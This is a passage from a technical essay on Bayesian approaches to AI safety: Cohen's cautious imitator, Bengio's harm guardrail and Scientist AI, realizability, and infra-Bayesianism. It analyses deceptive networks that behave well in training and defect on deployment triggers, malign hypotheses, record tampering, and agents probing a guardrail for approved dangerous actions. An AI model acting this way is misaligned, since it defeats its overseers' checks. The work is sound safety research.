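The main theorem compares what happens under the imitator with what would have happened under the demonstrator. Let $B$ be any event in the first $t$ steps, such as an accident, and let $p$ be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let $E$ be the event that the true policy always stays in the top set, and let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of possible actions. Define

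$$s_\alpha = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right), \qquad X = \frac{t^2 s_\alpha}{27\,p}$$

Then, under the imitator,

$$P(B \text{ and } E) \le \frac{t^2 s_\alpha}{\left(\log X - 3\log\log\left(1 + X^{1/3}\right)\right)^3}$$

The theorem assumes that the true policy is on the list, and that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

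The bound goes to zero as $p$ does. If the demonstrator would never cause an accident, the imitator can cause one only if the true policy has left the top set. In the example, where $\alpha$ is 0.0025, the chance of a wrong answer on the date is therefore at most 1%.

For events that the demonstrator merely makes unlikely, the bound is extremely weak. The quantity $s_\alpha$ is an upper bound on the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all steps. With $\alpha$ at 0.0025, it is about 14 billion, whereas the actual sum in the example is about 3. Over 100 steps, the theorem then limits an event's probability to less than 1 only if the demonstrator would cause it with a probability below about $10^{-22{,}000}$. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

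Their simulation went much better than the theorem guarantees. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose four restaurant features for each of three fussy clients, who quit if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 policies, with $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$. After 1,000 steps of one run, the policies in its top set assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one combination of features, so it used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. But the true policy was among those it considered, and the computer could do the Bayesian calculation exactly.

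In the discussion of the work, a commenter worried that a group of neural networks used to approximate the posterior might all make the same mistakes. michaelcohen agreed that they might and replied, "I only claim to solve the inner alignment problem in theory", meaning for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

The rule for acting matters here as much as the posterior does. Developers often train a model to earn reward while penalising its KL divergence from a base model. Suppose the base model is a Bayesian mixture, and a false hypothesis with weight $2^{-20}$ predicts that the demonstrator would carry out some disastrous plan. The inequality behind the $\log(1/w)$ bound applies to false hypotheses too, so acting as this one predicts incurs a total penalty of at most 20 bits, however long the plan lasts. A system that expects enough reward from the plan will carry it out despite the penalty. *RL,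 but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends using the cautious imitator as the base model instead. If any policy in the top set gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator, and the penalty for taking that action is infinite.

### Whether to start with the ideal

Kosoy and Hubinger disagreed about whether results like these help with the networks that developers train. The argument for starting with the ideal learner is that it separates failures caused by approximation from failures that would occur without it. An exact Bayesian with unlimited computation makes no approximation errors, so if a malign hypothesis can still mislead it, better approximation won't solve the problem. Kosoy made this point when she remarked that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians. She thought that researchers could find heuristics for applying a solution to deep learning.

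Hubinger had said that most of the danger lies where gradient descent departs from Bayes. Cohen pointed out that if the problem arose for networks but not for perfect Bayesians, greater intelligence would seem to remove it. Hubinger disagreed, writing that in that case a *less efficient training process* would remove the problem, not a more intelligent model. Exact Bayesian updating takes so much computation that, however much developers had, they would get more out of something like SGD. On this view, developers wouldn't move towards the ideal as computers improve.

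Cohen answered by imagining a Bayesian learner that ignores obviously wrong hypotheses. It would need much less computation and have nearly the same posterior, so it should avoid the failure equally well. If it also overlooked plausible hypotheses, the failure could return, but the learner would be less intelligent. So he thought that competence, not wasted computation, would explain why a Bayesian learner was safe.

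Kosoy answered that there is no sharp line between Bayesian learning and SGD. She expects any effective learning algorithm to have about the same *sample complexity* (the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy) as Bayesian learning with some sufficiently rich prior. She added that researchers would still have to prove this for a given algorithm and then modify the algorithm so that it holds back when its confidence is low.

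Hubinger accepted that SGD must be doing something approximately Bayesian at some level, but he doubted that it would inherit useful properties such as error bounds. The cautious imitator, for example, must compare several leading hypotheses, but a training run produces one network.

Kosoy's claim about sample complexity could be true without making SGD safer. Sample complexity concerns how many errors a learner makes, while safety also depends on which errors they are. Even an exact mixture can keep its total loss within 20 bits and incur all of it on the one prediction that matters. Safety would therefore depend mostly on her second step, making the algorithm hold back. Hubinger's point about computation is only a prediction about what developers will choose. If they choose SGD, a Bayesian analysis could still describe it well enough to be useful, as it did for the small networks that Mingard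 and colleagues measured.

Kosoy also sketched a way to get a network to hold back. Developers would train it on artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior, where they know the true probabilities $q_i$ of the outcomes. If the network gives the outcomes probabilities $p_i$, it earns

$$1 - (1-\delta)\max_i \frac{p_i + \varepsilon}{q_i + \varepsilon}$$

and if it asks for help, it earns 0. With $\delta$ at 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. Giving a probability of 0.5 to an outcome whose true probability is 0.01 earns about −22. The network therefore does best if it predicts only when it is confident that it isn't greatly overestimating any outcome. Kosoy said that the details were probably not quite right.

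Hubinger objected that the trained network might not optimise this reward. It might do well in training because it has some other goal, and then act on that goal once it recognises that training is over. Kosoy replied that the artificial worlds contain no information about the real one, so the network could not recognise the real world if it were like another draw from the same prior. Hubinger thought that any competitive system would need access to something like text from the internet, which would let it distinguish the real world from the artificial ones.

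Kosoy eventually told Hubinger that his objection was to realizability, not to the difference between deep learning and Bayes. Hubinger agreed that this was the difficulty, given her definition of realizability, but he seriously doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

### A Bayesian check on harmful actions

The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and various co-authors have since worked on specifying a system that would still be trained by gradient descent, but with a Bayesian posterior as the target. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a guardrail, a check that blocks an agent's proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. The hypotheses are theories of how the world works, and each gives a probability of harm for each action in its context.

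Averaging over the theories can hide a serious risk. Suppose one theory has a posterior weight of 0.95 and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while the true theory has a weight of 0.05 and gives it a 90% chance. The average is about 4.6%, so a guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 10% chance of harm would allow it.

Bengio and colleagues instead look for the most cautious theory that is still plausible. They form a top set with the same $\alpha$ rule as the imitator and take the highest probability of harm that any theory in it gives. Let $w$ be the prior of the true theory $\tau^*$ and $\delta$ the chance of failure that we are willing to accept. If $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every proposed action $x$,

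$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \text{top set}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

The proof is the same as for the imitator. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory never leaves the top set, so the highest figure in the set is at least as high as the true theory's. In the example, the guardrail would use 90% and block the action if $\alpha$ is at most 0.05.

Another proof covers data that consist of independent draws from one fixed source. In this case, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. After enough data, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true probability. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, so a user couldn't tell when the protection had begun.

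Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions. One of 1,024 possible hidden patterns determined the average reward for each action, and a reward above a certain threshold counted as an explosion and ended the episode. An agent seeking high rewards therefore risked explosions. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each.

With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Since each pattern had a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee would need an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is towards the low end of the range, where the guardrail was extremely conservative.

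The guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires, but with large values of $\alpha$ this was misleading because the overestimates came mainly from less dangerous actions. The guardrail usually *underestimated* the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

A case like that of the honest and imitating hypotheses arises when a system learns about harm from records. One theory predicts whether harm occurs, and another predicts whether someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If an agent tampers with the records, the data will favour the second theory, because the system sees only the records. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping $\alpha$ small enough for both theories to stay in the top set. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to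 tamper.

### Scientist AI

The guardrail needs something to estimate the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without having goals in it. Its target is a posterior that weights each theory in proportion to its likelihood times a prior that favours short descriptions. If the prior halves with each extra bit, a theory ten bits shorter than another that fits equally well gets 1,024 times the weight. The proposal doesn't limit the length of a theory or specify the language for describing theories, so Sterkenburg's point about the choice of language applies to it.

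Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for realistic theories. The proposal is to use *amortised inference*, training a network in advance to approximate the posterior so that answering each later question takes little computation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio described training with stochastic gradient descent on an objective "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor".

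Ordinary language-model training also has a Bayesian predictor as its optimum, for the reason given in the derivation from log loss, so this property doesn't by itself distinguish Scientist AI from existing systems. However, a language model predicts what people will write, whereas the Scientist AI predictor is supposed to give the probability that a statement is true. For this purpose, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses training statements that carry their context, so that "someone claimed X" is a different statement from "X". The predictor can then explain why people make a claim without treating the claim as true.

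The other main part of the design is what LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, calls *consequence invariance* in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause in the world, so training gives it no incentive to learn to influence events. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as limiting a system's goals and its means of acting while continuing to increase its intelligence.

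A user could still attach the predictor to software that uses it to find the best action for achieving some goal and then takes that action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* excludes this from its guarantees, which cover only goals that arise inside the predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on a forum, argues that no property of the system keeps the predictor out of such software, and that this depends on a commitment by whoever governs its use. LawZero responds by having separate code take any actions and adding a guardrail that withholds answers it classifies as too risky.

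### When the posterior is only approximate

The theorem behind the guardrail assumes the exact posterior, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem. Some errors are easy to allow for. If the network's weight for every theory is within a factor of 10 of the correct weight, a designer can make $\alpha$ ten times smaller and the true theory will be in the top set with the same probability. If the network's estimate of harm under each theory is off by at most 0.01, the designer can add 0.01 to the bound.

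Training doesn't usually provide such guarantees, because it reduces an average error. Suppose the true theory has a posterior weight of 0.001, and the network leaves it out and rescales the others. The KL divergence from the network's distribution to the posterior, which many approximation methods try to minimise, is only 0.0014 bits. If the missing theory was the only one that predicted harm, the guardrail could assign almost no risk to an action that is nearly certain to cause it. The divergence in the opposite direction would be infinite and would reveal the omission, but estimating it directly requires samples from the true posterior, which nobody has.

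An agent can make such gaps matter more than their frequency suggests. If the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in a million, an agent that proposes actions at random will rarely find it, but one that learns which rewarding actions get through may find it quickly. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and also warn that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

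*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses the problem of imperfect training. According to LawZero's account, the predictor could cause serious harm only if it were dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and training does not encourage such coordination. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then extremely small, under conditions that the argument states. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the related claim that predictors with goals of their own occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

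The strength of this argument depends on how independent the errors are. If harm required 20 particular wrong answers, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 20 would be $10^{-20}$. But one network gives all the answers, so a single flaw in what it has learned could produce all 20 errors. Michael Cohen's commenter had the same worry about groups of networks. The claim about the space of predictors also has to hold for the predictors that gradient descent reaches, and that depends on whether the Bayesian model describes the training process.

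## Whether the truth is among the hypotheses

The guarantees for the cautious imitator and for the guardrail depend on realizability, and how plausible that assumption is varies with the reading.

If the Bayesian model represents the training process, realizability means that some setting of the network's parameters computes the function we want on every input, not just on the training data. This is often plausible, because large networks can compute a huge variety of functions. But training may still produce a different function, so realizability alone gives little assurance about the trained network.

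On the trained-model reading, the hypotheses are the tasks or sources in the training data, and realizability means that the present input comes from one of them. This assumption can easily be false. In the urn example, the memorising predictor gave red a probability of 0.70 when the urn was half red, because none of the training urns was half red. Real networks sometimes do better than the memorising predictor on unfamiliar tasks, but the derivation from log loss doesn't explain why.

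On the ideal-learner reading, the safety theorems assume that one of the programs on the list exactly matches the world or the demonstrator. A designer can make the list longer but still can't check that the true program is on it. Some other results, such as Bushnaq's bound, don't need this assumption. That bound compares the learner with any parameter setting we choose, whether or not it is the true one.

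### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 70% of the time, and gives them equal priors. The coin is in fact fair. The KL divergence from the truth to each hypothesis is its average extra log loss per toss. In nats,

$$\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.4}+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.6}\approx 0.020, \qquad \tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7}+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.3}\approx 0.087$$

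Each toss therefore favours 0.4 by 0.067 nats on average. After 100 tosses the expected log odds are about 6.7 nats, or nearly 800 to 1, though the 0.7 hypothesis is still ahead by chance about one time in seven. After 1,000 tosses the expected log odds correspond to about $10^{29}$ to 1, and the learner is almost certain of the 0.4 hypothesis, which is false.

The posterior again doesn't show that the truth is missing, but anyone who compared the winning hypothesis with the data would quickly notice. Under the 0.4 hypothesis, 1,000 tosses should produce about 400 heads, give or take 15, but the coin has produced about 500.

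The mistake costs the learner money if it bets. It values a ticket that pays 100 on tails at about 60, so it will pay 55 for a ticket worth 50. It loses 5 per ticket on average, and more tosses make it more confident. Mixture prediction still does nearly as well as the best hypothesis on the list, as the $\log(1/w)$ bound requires. But the best hypothesis loses 0.020 nats per toss relative to the truth, so its total excess loss grows without limit.

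Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, as data accumulate the posterior becomes confined to a set of hypotheses called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but otherwise it can contain several hypotheses, and the posterior may never converge to a fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, gave conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even when the model has infinitely many parameters.

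The learner also fails to settle when the coin is fair and the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. Each head moves the log odds 0.41 nats towards 0.6 and each tail moves them 0.41 nats back, so they follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses they are typically about 40 nats from even. The learner is therefore nearly certain of one hypothesis most of the time, and occasionally switches to being nearly certain of the other. Its predictions would be exactly right if it gave each hypothesis a weight of one half, but Bayes' rule doesn't keep the weights equal.

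More data will usually correct a bad prior, but not the lack of a true hypothesis. Jewson (2026) makes this point in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* for models with a finite number of parameters, and adds that the posterior's margins of error are no longer reliable when the model is wrong. He also notes that a single unusual observation can change the result a lot, because log loss goes to infinity as the predicted probability goes to zero. In the example of the honest and imitating hypotheses, one slip by the demonstrator before the date would eliminate both and leave the poor hypothesis with all the weight. A designer can avoid this by making every hypothesis allow for occasional slips.

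### When the posterior abandons the best hypothesis

A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses don't include the truth can fail to find even the closest hypothesis it has. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example.

A fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, $x$ was a random number between −1 and 1, and $y$ was noise around zero. On tails, both were exactly zero. The learner had to predict $y$ from $x$. In one version, its hypotheses were polynomials of degree up to 50, all of which wrongly assumed that the noise was equally strong everywhere, when half the points had none. The best hypothesis was still the simplest, a flat line at zero, which gave the correct average of $y$ for every $x$ and had a substantial prior probability. Yet as the data accumulated, the posterior moved to more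 and more complicated models, and the predictions of $y$ were poor.

The complicated curves get more posterior weight because their mixture can imitate the uneven noise, which no single hypothesis on the list can express. If many curves pass close to zero at $x=0$ and disagree elsewhere, their mixture makes a narrow prediction at $x=0$ and wider ones elsewhere. The mixture therefore has a lower log loss than the flat line, but its average prediction is worse. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares about log loss. Someone who uses the same posterior for another purpose, such as predicting $y$ with a small squared error, has no such assurance.

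Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, usually below 1, so that each observation counts for less. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ from the data. In the polynomial example, it chose about 0.4 and then predicted well. Lowering $\eta$ helps when a good hypothesis is on the list. In the coin example, an $\eta$ of 0.4 would reduce the expected log odds after 100 tosses from 6.7 nats to 2.7, or about 14 to 1, but the learner would still eventually become certain of the 0.4 hypothesis.

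Grünwald and van Ommen showed the failure in simulations but didn't prove it, and they say more study is needed to learn whether it happens with real data. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial problem. With a single model with many parameters, the posterior eventually concentrated on the best hypothesis, but only after far more data than a correct model would need.

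### An imitator larger than its demonstrator

michaelcohen's defence of realizability, that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator, answers the objection that a program which copies a person may be too large to be on the list. It doesn't settle how much weight the program gets, and a commenter on his post guessed that the prior of the correct model was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$. The $\log(1/w)$ bound would then allow $10^{14}$ bits of extra loss.

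Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail on the first few observations. He thought the important comparison was between the truth's weight and that of the models that survive this stage and deliberately err later. If he is right, the truth's tiny prior matters less than how the prior divides its weight between correct and malign models.

Abram Demski (2021) rejected the defence in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He thought it unrealistic to assume that no competitor would ever make a luckier guess than the best hypothesis. He wrote that even if his behaviour were entirely deterministic, a list of hypotheses would need at least $10^{100}$ entries to include an exact copy of his brain, so the method would need at least $10^{100}$ times the brain's processing power.

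Cohen's theorem does allow for lucky competitors, provided $\alpha$ is well below the prior of the true policy. But the top set can contain up to about $1/\alpha$ policies. If that prior is $10^{-100}$, the imitator might have to consult more than $10^{100}$ policies before each action. So Demski's figure is best taken as an estimate of how much computation the guarantee requires, which is far more than is feasible.

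The theorem doesn't cover a designer who settles for a close copy of the demonstrator, and the coin example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the best honest policy on the list loses 0.0010 nats per demonstration relative to the truth, while a malign policy that is slightly more accurate on everyday matters loses 0.0009. After 100,000 demonstrations, the malign policy has gained 10 nats on the honest one on average, which multiplies the odds in its favor by about 22,000. With enough demonstrations, the honest policy drops out of the top set, no matter how small a positive $\alpha$ the designer chose.

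### A learner inside the world it models

Imitation is easier because the learner only has to model one person. A system that models the whole world is part of what it models, a situation that Demski and Scott Garrabrant called embedded agency in a 2019 paper of that name. A complete model of the world would include the computer that runs the model, so the model can't fit inside that computer unless the world is simple enough to compress.

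Cohen also answered the objection that the learner would have to model itself. He argued that the learner can model only the world outside its computer, assuming that nothing breaks into the computer, and that this model is as true as a model of everything as long as the assumption holds. Demski disagreed but set the matter aside without giving reasons. Cohen's answer does remove the self-reference, but the outside world is still enormous and contains other computers. His answer also stops applying if someone tampers with the machine, and a safety argument should cover that case.

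Even in a very small world, the truth can be missing from the hypotheses if there are other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of a game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. Suppose the class is every strategy that takes at most a second to compute. Computing a strategy that does well against all of these may involve considering many of them and so take longer than a second. If Bob uses such a strategy, it is outside the class that Alice considers.

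Researchers call this the *grain of truth problem*. It resembles Putnam's argument against computable universal predictors, since in both cases a method that works for a whole class tends to fall outside that class. Kosoy and Pathak say that finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner remains an open problem, despite some progress.

The usual alternative is to drop the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses and require only that the learner do nearly as well as the best member of some class. For prediction with log loss, mixtures achieve this. It is much harder for a learner that acts, because it sees only the result of the action it took. Kosoy and Pathak note that in one standard setting, the bound on the learner's shortfall grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class. For a million policies, that is a factor of 1,000, whereas the extra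 log loss in the mixture bound is only about 20 bits.

### Training on artificial worlds

Kosoy's plan to train a predictor on artificial worlds depends on treating the real world as one more draw from the prior that generated the artificial ones. This is a stronger requirement than having a true hypothesis on the list, as her exchange with Hubinger under michaelcohen's post showed. If it holds, the network's record in training would be good evidence about its later behaviour. Kosoy estimated that if developers ran the network in $n$ artificial worlds, each for as long as the planned deployment, they could reduce the chance of failure to the order of $1/n$.

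Hubinger's counterexample involved RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. A network could behave well until it sees the factors, which developers can't show it in training because they don't know them. Kosoy's assumption would address this, since a trigger too rare to appear in many training worlds would be equally rare in deployment. Hubinger returned to his point about the internet, where a network could look up whether anyone had factored the number.

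How far the training record protects us depends on how typical the real world is. Let $\varepsilon$ be the network's failure rate averaged over worlds drawn from the prior, and let $w$ be the prior weight of the real one. The real world contributes $w$ times its own failure rate to the average, so

$$P(\text{failure in the real world}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

If $w$ is $2^{-20}$ and the network fails in one artificial world in a million, the right side is about 1 and the bound is useless. Kosoy said that bounds of this kind scale with the prior probability of the true environment. A world that contains the internet may need far more than 20 bits to specify, so the typical draws used to train a network may include nothing like it.

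Kosoy also argued that the plan could be competitive. If an algorithm produces a deliberately false prediction, it must contain the knowledge that the prediction is false. A similarly powerful algorithm could use that knowledge to withhold such a prediction. Such an algorithm needn't contain facts about our world, so developers could find it using artificial data alone.

Hubinger doubted that a search would find it. He said successful network designs suit the kinds of data common in our world, and he didn't expect much from training on a general simplicity prior. He also thought almost any simple goal would be enough for a deceptive network, while an honest one would need a complicated goal matching what its developers wanted. Kosoy answered that this explains failures after a change of circumstances, which her assumption excludes, and that the reward in her proposal isn't complicated.

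Hubinger had another objection, which doesn't depend on the internet. He wrote that if training finds a single hypothesis and a deceptive one is easier to find, a correct one elsewhere in the class "is cold comfort". This is a good objection to realizability in the ordinary sense, which requires only that the true hypothesis be in the class. It doesn't refute Kosoy's stronger assumption, under which the deceptive network would have no way to recognise deployment. Hubinger and Kosoy were using "realizability" for both assumptions, and the stronger one is much less likely to be true.

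### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy's response to the failure of realizability is *infra-Bayesianism*, which she and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to its members. It can therefore describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. In the 2021 thread, Kosoy said that such a hypothesis would model only the parts of reality that the available computing resources allow.

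For the coin, a hypothesis might be that the chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. This is true of a fair coin, even though the learner never singled out 0.5. The learner then chooses the action with the best worst case,

$$\max_{a}\; \min_{P \in \text{set}} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward} \mid a]$$

Under the rule in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), it would pay at most 40 for a ticket worth 100 on heads and at most 30 for one worth 100 on tails. So it would turn down the tails ticket at 55, on which the Bayesian learner lost 5 on average. It would also turn down a tails ticket at 35, which would gain it 15 on average.

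Hypotheses can leave out much more than this. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) describe a kind of hypothesis that contains, for each situation, one recommended action and some prediction about its consequences, but no claim about any other action.

Updating also needs a new rule. If the learner applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, the worst case after an observation may differ from the one it planned for, and it may abandon a plan that was best beforehand. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the theory prevents this. Each distribution has a constant that records the value of the possibilities ruled out by observations. Suppose a distribution gave an event a probability of 0.5 and predicted an expected reward of 0.8 if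 the event did not happen. Once the event happens, the learner adds 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8) to that distribution's constant. Its later comparisons then still take account of the reward each distribution predicted if the event had not happened.

Most of the theorems concern *regret*, the shortfall from a benchmark. In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees what follows, and its choices have no lasting effect on the world. The benchmark here is $V^*$, the most that someone who knew the true set could guarantee per round. Over $T$ rounds,

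$$R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]$$

Kosoy proved in 2024 that, for a large class of these problems, the regret over $T$ rounds need grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a wider range of decisions, including some in which actions change the state of the world. Neither result provided an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time.

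Kosoy and Pathak found one in October 2026 for a special case, in which the options and outcomes form balls and unknown linear equations connect an option to its average outcome. Their learner chooses the option whose worst case looks best and repeats it until the average outcome differs enough from what it has learned, then revises its beliefs and chooses again. The number of revisions grows only with $\log T$, and the regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors.

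Small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), make it NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists. Finding the best option would then be hard even for a learner that knew the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best option is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

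These theorems weaken the realizability assumption, but they still require one of the sets on the list to be true. A designer can always add the hypothesis that anything might happen, which is certainly true but guarantees only the worst possible reward. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the most informative true hypothesis the designer can supply, and nobody has shown how to find good ones for the real world. Low regret, like low log loss, also doesn't guarantee safety. Over a million rounds, a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ allows a shortfall of 1,000, which could all come from one disastrous round.

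Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems in which the state never changes. In their main test, one of two options usually gave a higher reward, but in "risky" worlds it also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considered both safe and risky worlds but assigned them no probabilities. When 99% of worlds were risky, it had a catastrophe rate of 4%, against 65% for a Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a prior of 1%. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

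The risky worlds were always among the Bayesian agent's hypotheses, but it gave them too little weight. The experiment is therefore evidence about bad priors, not about the truth being missing from the hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't yet achieve what the theorems show is possible.

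## Whether training keeps many hypotheses or finds one

Including the true hypothesis helps a learner only if that hypothesis still affects its predictions when the others are wrong. With exact Bayesian updating it always does, because data from the true hypothesis can't reduce its weight to zero. But a training run produces one network, and the functions that other runs might have produced have no effect on that network. The guarantees for the cautious imitator and the guardrail depend on comparing hypotheses, so they apply to a trained network only if training leaves several hypotheses to compare.

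### What it costs to use one hypothesis

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved error bounds for MAP prediction and compared them with a much smaller bound for mixture prediction, which they credit to Solomonoff. All these bounds assume that the true hypothesis is on the list with prior $w$. The error is the sum, over all steps and outcomes, of the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. The table lists the bounds on the expected value of this sum, along with the bound that Cohen and colleagues proved on how often their imitator asks for help.

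| Method | What the bound limits | Bound | Value if $w$ is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture prediction | Total squared error | $\ln(1/w)$ | 14 |
| MAP prediction, with a fresh choice of hypothesis after every observation | Total squared error | $21/w$ | 21 million |
| Cautious imitator with two actions and $\alpha = w/10$ | Sum of the cubed probabilities of asking | $2\alpha^{-3}(24/w + 12)$ | $5 \times 10^{28}$ |

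The imitator's bound grows with the fourth power of $1/w$, because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$. Cohen and colleagues note that in theory their case resembles MAP prediction more than mixture prediction.

A version of an example from Poland and Hutter shows why the MAP bound can't be much better. The true sequence is all ones, and $N$ hypotheses have equal weight. One predicts ones forever. Each of the others predicts ones before a certain step and zeros from then on, with one switching at each of the first $N-1$ steps. If ties go to the hypothesis that switches soonest, MAP prediction is wrong at each of these steps, since each error eliminates only one hypothesis. With a million hypotheses, that is 999,999 errors. The mixture loses about 20 bits in total and always gives the correct symbol a probability of at least 1/2.

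Ordinary statistical hypotheses cause less trouble. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the hypotheses are coins with different biases and the true coin is fair. The total error is still proportional to $1/w$, but it is made up of tiny errors over an enormous number of steps, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. The bad case arises only when hypotheses predict perfectly and then suddenly change, as malign hypotheses do.

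Even the $21/w$ bound assumes that the learner drops a hypothesis that has erred. Developers usually fix a network's parameters before deploying it, so the network keeps using the same function however often it errs, a situation neither bound covers.

### Hypotheses that take turns to err

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a harder case in a comment on michaelcohen's post. A learner has $N$ hypotheses about a person, one of which is correct, and faces $N$ decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action, and only the correct one disagrees. On each of the other decisions, a different wrong hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which are right.

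At each decision, therefore, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and the learner can't tell whether that hypothesis is mistaken or is the only correct one. Christiano concluded that the learner has to ask the person about all $N$ decisions, so the number of queries grows as $1/w$ rather than $\log(1/w)$. Cohen replied that the situation isn't quite symmetrical, since the answers eliminate some hypotheses along the way, but he accepted the conclusion. If the dangerous decision is equally likely to come at any point, the learner makes about $N/2$ queries on average, because the person's answer about that decision eliminates every wrong hypothesis.

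Mixture prediction fails here while staying within its error bound. If there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses and the dangerous decision comes first, it assigns the catastrophic action a probability of 0.999, yet its error is only about 10 bits.

Kosoy answered with a procedure that needs fewer queries if malign hypotheses start with little weight. Let $\delta$ be a lower bound on the prior of the true hypothesis and $\varepsilon$ an upper bound on the combined prior of all malign hypotheses. There are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a prior below $\delta$. Before each decision, it adds up the priors of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 to get $p_0$, and of those that predict 1 to get $p_1$. It outputs 0 if $p_0 > p_1 + \varepsilon$ or $p_1 = 0$, and it outputs 1 if $p_1 >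 p_0 + \varepsilon$ or $p_0 = 0$. Otherwise, it makes a query.

Malign hypotheses can add at most $\varepsilon$ to either side. If 0 leads by more than $\varepsilon$, it would still lead without them, so the learner makes the same choice it would make using only the harmless hypotheses.

To count the queries, note that the learner asks only when the two sides are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. While the surviving weight is much larger than $\varepsilon$, each side holds nearly half of it, and the answer eliminates one side. The weight therefore falls to about $\varepsilon$ after roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. From then on each query eliminates at least one hypothesis, and every hypothesis weighs at least $\delta$, so only about $\varepsilon/\delta$ more queries are possible. Up to constant factors, the total is

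$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

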